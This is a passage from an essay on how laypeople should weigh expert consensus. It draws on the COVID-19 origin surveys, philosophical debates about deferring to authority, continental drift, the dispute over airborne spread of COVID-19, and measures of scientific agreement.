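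The critics are right that many of the respondents were specialists in a suitable field who had not studied this question closely. A virologist who works on hepatitis, for example, is not a relevant expert here and may have learned about Wuhan from the news. The survey is good evidence of what people in these fields believed, but weaker evidence of what someone would conclude after examining the early cases, the genome and the laboratory's work.

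### The superforecasters' estimate

In March 2024 the forecasting company Good Judgment published an estimate from its superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy rather than their field. They had ranked in the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 participants in forecasting contests. The company grew out of a research project led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had earlier found that famous experts tended to make worse political forecasts.

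Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports the forecasters' final estimates as 74% for a natural origin, 25% for a research accident and 1% for anything else. These are very close to the specialists' estimates of 77% for a natural origin and 21% for an accident. Ten of the 54 forecasters thought an accident was the most likely cause, and the two sides still disagreed after ten weeks of discussion.

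The forecasters mostly agreed on scientific matters such as how often viruses jump from animals to people. They disagreed more about how to interpret the behaviour of Chinese officials, a question virologists have no special skill in settling. Some thought an authoritarian government would hide information in any crisis it did not fully control, in which case the secrecy is almost no evidence of an accident. Others saw signs of a cover-up.

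An outsider should not count the two estimates as independent. Halstead, a co-author of the specialist survey, also commissioned the forecast. He gave the forecasters a reading list with arguments for both sides, including the "Proximal Origin" paper, and asked them questions partway through. Their estimate for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67% in the days after his questions, then recovered as they looked at genetic studies and historical rates. They also relied on much of the same published research as the specialists.

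Their track record helps less here than it would with an election, because they earned it on questions that were answered within a few years, and this one may never be. They said they would change their estimate if someone found an ancestor of the virus, an infected animal host, or records of Chinese researchers ordering matching DNA sequences.

### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

Official bodies reached different conclusions, partly because they used different evidence. WHO's panel relied mainly on published science and reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggested a natural origin, while the director-general said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration (WHO, 2025). Débarre and Hensel (2025), in *Theories of the origin of SARS-CoV-2*, also found that publications pointed to a natural origin, though the exact details remain unknown. In February 2026,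 23 of the panel's original members restated their conclusion in *Nature* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026, *COVID's origins*).

Intelligence agencies were more divided. A US review in 2021 reached no firm conclusion but leaned toward a natural origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, meaning it considered its evidence thin. In March, German newspapers reported that their country's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of an accident at 80–95% in 2020. That June, WHO's director-general said that neither WHO nor its panel had yet seen the intelligence reports or the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence in a secret report is.

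The US government went further than its agencies' cautious wording. In 2025 it put up a web page titled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released nearly 400 pages of records with a statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, that treated a laboratory leak as established.

The records were less conclusive. One was a May 2020 assessment in which analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave "equal weight" to a natural origin, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. They thought the Wuhan institute had everything needed for such an accident, but did not conclude that one had occurred. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* notes that ODNI's statement went beyond the documents. The group has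 campaigned for years to uncover evidence about the laboratory, so its caution is more persuasive than the same remark would be from a defender of the market theory.

ODNI also wrote in a 2026 press release that people now "widely" view the Wuhan research as the source of the pandemic. Most specialists in the 2024 survey did not hold that view, and Michigan Public reported in July 2026 that virologists who study pandemic origins were much less divided than the intelligence agencies. The dispute over secret records continued in November, when a retired CIA officer challenged ODNI's claim that it could release no more of them (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

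### What an outsider could reasonably conclude

Going by expert opinion alone, an outsider could reasonably think a natural origin about three times as likely as a research accident. The averages from the specialists and the superforecasters are both close to that, although together they count as little more than one source. Someone who gives more weight to WHO's panel, whose members spent over three years on the question, might put the chance of a natural origin as high as 90%, while someone who worries about the 970 missing answers and the unreleased records might stay nearer 60%. Few of the specialists would support near-certainty about an accident, and most would think even near-certainty about a natural origin went too far.

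Holmes, Rambaut and two colleagues, who wrote the "Proximal Origin" paper with a fifth colleague, still argue for a natural origin in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (2025). The University of Sydney's version of the article blames false balance in news reports for encouraging conspiracy theories. Giving both hypotheses equal time would indeed misrepresent the specialists surveyed, since about six leaned toward a natural origin for every one who leaned away from it. So would leaving out the possibility of an accident, to which they gave an average probability of 21%.

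A newspaper could report that four in five of the specialists who replied thought a natural origin more likely than not, that most of them were not certain, and that half saw major gaps in the evidence. "Experts agree" is a poor summary because it suggests a level of agreement like that in another survey, where 93% agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. Three quarters of these specialists put the probability of a natural origin at 95% or less. "Experts are divided" is no better, because it suggests two camps of similar size.

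## When deferring to experts is not enough

The specialists surveyed about the origin of COVID-19 gave probabilities that an outsider could adopt. But outsiders often have reasons of their own, such as something they have read or a step in an expert's argument that looks wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether an outsider should still use those reasons after hearing from an expert.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

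The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should adopt that belief and stop counting any earlier reasons for or against it. She compared this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority doesn't weigh it against being in a hurry. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticizes this view, which she calls the "preemption thesis".

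Her main argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an outsider on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. An outsider who always defers gets 90 answers right, while one who sides with herself in a random third of the disagreements gets about 80.

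In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects that this view leaves people with no protection against a bad authority. Someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that she does better by trusting her group's leaders, because the group has shaped how she judges. If a churchgoer's trusted pastor says women are morally inferior to men, she would have to disregard everything she knows about women. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can be a reason to stop treating someone as an authority. Lackey answers that a person must weigh evidence to see that a statement is outrageous, because she has to compare it with what she already knows.

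Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers. An adviser's word is evidence, often very strong, that we add to the other evidence we have, as jurors do with expert testimony. Advisers also have to be able to explain themselves. In one of her examples, an oncologist gives a patient a diagnosis that a colleague passed on without details. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it, so Lackey thinks the oncologist should not simply assert it.

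Lackey also thinks outsiders can do better than always deferring, for example by deferring unless they are certain the expert is wrong. Suppose the outsider in the example above feels certain of this on four of the 100 questions. If she is right about three of them, her score rises from 90 to 92. If she is right about only one, it falls to 88. The policy therefore helps only if outsiders who feel certain are right more than half the time.

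In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann doubts that such feelings are a good guide. He cites psychological research suggesting that incompetent people are often unaware of their incompetence, and points out that many true findings sound absurd to laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the player a chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the odds look equal, but switching wins two times out of three.

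Grundmann defends a narrower form of the replacement view. An expert has normally already considered an outsider's evidence about the subject, so an outsider who adds it to the expert's verdict counts it twice. The expert's verdict therefore replaces only the outsider's reasons about that subject, and only if the expert has taken them into account. Outsiders may still use logic, knowledge from other fields, information about what other experts think, and evidence the expert lacks, such as a patient's own feeling of pain. Grundmann has since defended the view in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026).

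If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, most patients can reject the advice because they would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. But Grundmann accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his view, that patients in an isolated community with no way to learn what other doctors think would have no reason to reject the advice. He suggests that they might still need a second opinion before acting, because their lives are at stake. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey further criticizes both the original view and modified versions of it.

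### An apparent mistake in an expert's argument

To compare the three positions, suppose a kidney specialist tells a newspaper that a blood test for kidney damage is right 95% of the time, whether or not the kidneys are damaged. He concludes that anyone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having damage. A reader who once took a statistics course thinks the specialist is wrong. If 1% of the people tested have damage, then among 10,000 people the test flags 95 of the 100 with damage and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 95 of the 590 positive results, or 16%, are correct.

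On Zagzebski's view, the reader should believe the 95% figure unless the mistake leads her to stop treating the specialist as an authority. Grundmann argues that Zagzebski can't consistently allow this exception, because once an authority has replaced the reader's own reasons, she can't use those reasons against it. He thinks the reader may use her objection because probability theory is not part of kidney medicine. Lackey would let her weigh it along with everything else.

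If the reader objected instead that healthy kidneys surely clear the preservative within hours, Grundmann would tell her to set the objection aside, since the specialist must know how kidneys work. Lackey would tell her to give it some weight, but presumably very little, so their advice would rarely lead her to different conclusions here.

But the specialist may have an answer to the statistical objection. Perhaps doctors order the test only for patients with symptoms, half of whom have damage. Then 4,750 of every 5,000 positive results would be correct, and the 95% figure would be right. The reader would have calculated correctly but assumed the wrong rate of damage, which depends on whom doctors test. An objection that looks purely mathematical can depend on a fact about the subject, so an outsider may not know which side of Grundmann's line it falls on.

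The reader should therefore ask about the apparent mistake. Until someone answers, she can trust the 95% figure less without concluding that 16% is correct. If the specialist did make a mistake, his argument fails, but other specialists may have better arguments for a similar figure.

### What to believe when experts split

Lackey points out that Zagzebski's view gives no clear guidance when two authorities contradict each other, because reasons that replace all others can't be weighed against one another. Grundmann can avoid this problem because he lets outsiders count how many experts take each side, though the outsiders then have to decide what to do with the count.

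An outsider could use the share of experts who hold a view as a measure of how confident to be in it. If 70 of 100 specialists think the preservative is harmful, the outsider would be 70% confident that it is. This is a sensible default when the outsider knows nothing else, but a share of experts is not a probability. Suppose 60 specialists each put the chance of harm at 55% and the other 40 put it at 5%. A majority thinks the preservative is probably harmful, but the average estimate across all 100 is 35%.

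Averaging the experts' probabilities is usually better, but it can be too cautious if they have different evidence. Suppose two researchers both start at 50%. One runs an animal experiment, the other studies hospital records, and each reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their average is 80%, but an outsider who combines the two independent pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%.

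Suspending judgement makes sense when equally qualified specialists are about evenly divided and the outsider has no other evidence. It is a mistake when the split is lopsided, because anyone able to hire a few dissenters could then stop the public from reaching any conclusion. It also doesn't settle what to do, since a parent who can't decide whether a preservative is harmful still has to choose whether to buy food that contains it.

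The third option is to look for the better-informed subgroup, for instance by giving epidemiologists more weight than lung doctors on whether a gas shortens lives. This can go wrong if the outsider picks the subgroup whose answer she already likes. It can also go wrong because people may choose a specialty they already believe in. Most professional astrologers believe in astrology, for example, but having studied it longest is not a reason to trust them more.

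In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) shares Levy's doubts that outsiders can judge disagreements between experts. But outsiders who only want to know who has studied the exact question can guard against wishful thinking by choosing the relevant fields before learning what experts in those fields believe.

### Continental drift

Sometimes most specialists agree and are wrong. In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the rocks on either side of the Atlantic matched. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, had been found in both southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers had also left marks in places that are now hot, including India.

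Most geologists rejected the theory, especially in the United States. Many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the sea. They also objected, with good reason, that Wegener could not say what moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving by many metres a year, hundreds of times faster than it really moves.

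By 1931 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, but he had little direct evidence for it. Much stronger evidence came from the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, cools, and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. Because the field occasionally reverses, a spreading sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. Surveys found such stripes over the next few years, and by about 1970 most geologists accepted that continents move.

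An outsider in 1930 who used Anderson's ranking would have sided with the critics, since they were geologists and Wegener was a meteorologist. That would have been reasonable but wrong. Still, the outsider could have learned that the question was open. Petroleum geologists had debated drift at a symposium in New York in 1926 and published the papers, and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit was a prominent supporter of the theory. The critics had shown that Wegener's mechanism failed, but not that the continents had stayed in place. An outsider could reasonably have thought drift unlikely, but had no good reason to call it disproved.

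### Airborne spread of COVID-19

The early dispute about how COVID-19 spreads moved much faster. On 28 March 2020 WHO wrote on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughing, sneezing and speaking, and that these were too heavy to hang in the air.

There was already some evidence against such a flat denial. On 17 March researchers had reported that the virus survived for three hours in fine airborne particles in a laboratory. A week before that, 61 members of a choir in Washington state had rehearsed together. Fifty-three of them became ill, counting probable cases, and two died. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the outbreak the day after WHO's tweet.

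None of this proved that the virus usually spread through the air. The laboratory had produced the particles with a machine, and the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks. COVID-19 also seemed to spread much less easily than measles, a well-known airborne disease. These were reasons for uncertainty. Nobody had shown that airborne spread did not happen, but WHO had presented its denial as a fact.

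An outsider who knew some physics could also have found a problem in infection-control guidance, which commonly treated particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that soon fall to the ground. In still air, particles this small fall at a speed proportional to the square of their diameter. A 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, and a 10-micrometre one takes about eight minutes. Grundmann would allow an outsider to raise this objection because it comes from physics rather than medicine. But it shows only that larger particles can stay in the air for minutes, not that they carry enough virus to infect anyone.

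On 6 July 2020 Lidia Morawska, who studies airborne particles, and Donald Milton, who studies how respiratory viruses spread, published an appeal to take airborne transmission seriously, with the support of 239 scientists. Like other petitions, it could not show what share of specialists agreed. It still deserved attention because many signers studied how particles move through air and because others could check its argument. Three days later WHO acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. WHO gave this route more prominence in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" on its website that December.

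This was a failure of an official body more than of a measured consensus, since nobody seems to have surveyed the relevant experts in early 2020. The question was also hybridized, in Ballantyne's sense. An outsider who looked for the relevant fields would have found both infection control and aerosol science, and would have noticed that aerosol scientists were much less sure of WHO's answer.

### Counting the times consensus held

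Cases where experts turned out to be wrong are memorable. Sceptics often reason from them that scientists have been sure and wrong before, so they may well be wrong now. Vickers's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever when history is full of revolutions in thinking?* begins with examples of this kind, including the belief that the shape of a skull reveals a person's mental strengths.

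The examples are a selected sample, much like the scientists quoted in the news. Suppose specialists agree on 1,000 claims over a century and later abandon 20 of them. A popular history describes 15 of the failures and five of the successes. Its readers might conclude that expert consensus is wrong 75% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

Anyone who cites Wegener as a dissenter who was right should also count Duesberg, who denied that a virus causes AIDS, and Pauling, who promoted vitamin C as a cancer treatment. To learn how often lone dissenters are right, we would need a list of them made before anyone knew how their disputes would end. Nobody seems to have made a complete one.

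### Vickers's conditions for a claim that will last

Vickers has tried to say which claims are safe from being overturned. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that an outsider should ignore the scientific evidence itself and look only at the scientists. A claim will last as long as science does if it meets two conditions:

- At least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and call it an established scientific fact.
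- Those scientists form a large, international community with a substantial diversity of perspectives.

Vickers writes that no scientific claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned. His examples include "smoking causes cancer" and the claim that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Such claims leave room for new discoveries. For example, researchers may change their minds about how smoking causes cancer without doubting that it does.

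In *Science evaluation and future‑proof science* (2023), the philosopher Nicola Mößner asks when a community is diverse enough and points out that a mix of genders and ethnic backgrounds does not guarantee a mix of perspectives. She also thinks it would be odd if scientists could not have agreed on facts before universities admitted women. Vickers replies in *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?* that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that fails them may still be an established fact.

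Vickers's diversity requirement answers the point about women but makes his historical record less impressive. Nineteenth-century physicists were confident of claims that later physicists rejected. Vickers doesn't count these as failures, because the physicists were nearly all wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he is free to set the bar that high. But if we can decide after a claim has failed that its supporters were not diverse enough, the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence for his view.

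The number of claims tested also matters. If 30 randomly chosen claims had met the conditions and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 claims, it could be no more than about 0.3%. Vickers lists 30 examples in his book, but he chose them because they seemed secure, and many claims that meet his conditions are too recent to have faced a long test.

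The 95% threshold is also hard to apply. In the large survey by Vickers and his colleagues, agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of 95%, though few claims are more secure. Where no survey exists, Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences and in their journals. Mößner objects that outsiders may not know which conferences matter and that journals are an imperfect guide to quality. Vickers answers that a chatbot can now name the main conferences and journals in seconds, though he admits it can't report what happened at the conferences.

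Even so, his rule of thumb would have helped with continental drift, since anyone who read the papers from the New York symposium would have seen that geologists were still arguing.

### A citation-network test

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to test for consensus without asking scientists their views. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), they studied which papers on a question cite one another. They reasoned that if researchers are divided, the papers should form separate clusters that mostly cite their own members, and that these clusters should merge as researchers come to agree.

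They measured this with modularity, which compares the citations inside each cluster with the number we would expect by chance. In its simplest form, which ignores the direction of citations:

modularity = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of citation links in the network, L is the number of links inside a cluster, d is the number of link ends that belong to papers in that cluster, and Σ sums over the clusters. Suppose two equal camps have 100 links in total, with 45 inside each camp and 10 between them. Each camp has 100 link ends, so the modularity is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 0.40. With 30 links inside each camp and 40 between them, the modularity falls to 0.10.

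Shwed and Bearman followed such divisions over time and found several patterns. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) describes climate research as a spiral, in which scientists quickly turn recent answers into new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

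Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that this method treats every citation as agreement and a lack of citations as disagreement. Scientists also cite papers to attack them, so two camps that constantly criticize each other could look united. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood how the method uses clusters. They added that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which the method was meant to avoid.

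Their reply explains why they left the distinction out, but an outsider still can't be sure what a change in modularity means. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* applied a similar measure to two decades of papers in two HIV/AIDS journals. Although scientists had long agreed that HIV causes AIDS, divisions generally grew from 1988 to 2008, probably at least partly because researchers specialized. Modularity also dropped sharply when the journals began labelling papers by discipline, a change unlikely to have settled any scientific dispute. The test is therefore more useful for checking a survey or an expert assessment than for replacing one.

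### Factual questions and policy choices

Even a perfect measure of consensus would settle only factual questions. Scientists are the right people to ask whether a preservative damages the kidneys, but whether to ban it also depends on how much people value health, cheap food and the freedom to choose. Kidney specialists have no special authority over those values.

We can separate the two in a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the preservative is harmful, H the harm a ban would then prevent, and C the cost of the ban. A ban is worthwhile if:

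p × H > C

Suppose specialists agree that p, the probability of harm, is 20%. Someone who considers the harm ten times as bad as the cost of a ban should support the ban, because she only needs p to be above 10%, while someone who considers it twice as bad should oppose the ban, because he needs p to be above 50%. Scientific agreement that p is 20% can't settle their dispute, because both can already accept everything the specialists say. If new evidence raised p to 60%, both should support the ban.

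The same calculation applies to airborne transmission. Opening windows was easy in spring 2020, so officials at WHO and elsewhere could have recommended it before settling how the virus spread, even if they thought airborne spread unlikely. Recommending tight-fitting masks for every health worker was harder to justify because there were not enough of them.

Most policies also involve factual questions from several fields. Levy's example is lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from COVID-19 but slowed the economy and isolated people. Economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring how these effects could harm health. Experts still disagree about how a recession affects deaths. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer in richer countries, yet other research finds that overall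 death rates tend to fall in recessions. Even if experts settled this question, people could still disagree about how to weigh a child's lost schooling against an older person's risk of death, as many did over the Great Barrington Declaration.

Some words combine a factual claim with a value judgment. When 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, they are partly reporting what they expect to happen and partly judging how bad it would be. An outsider has good reason to defer to them about what will happen. Their opinion about how bad it would be deserves a hearing, but climate research does not make someone an authority on how much present generations should sacrifice for future ones.

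Experts can still help people think about values. Lackey describes the ethics consultants at many American hospitals, who explain the options and help families and staff find a compromise but rarely tell doctors what to do. A scientist can help a government in a similar way by estimating the effects of several policies, including ones the scientist opposes.
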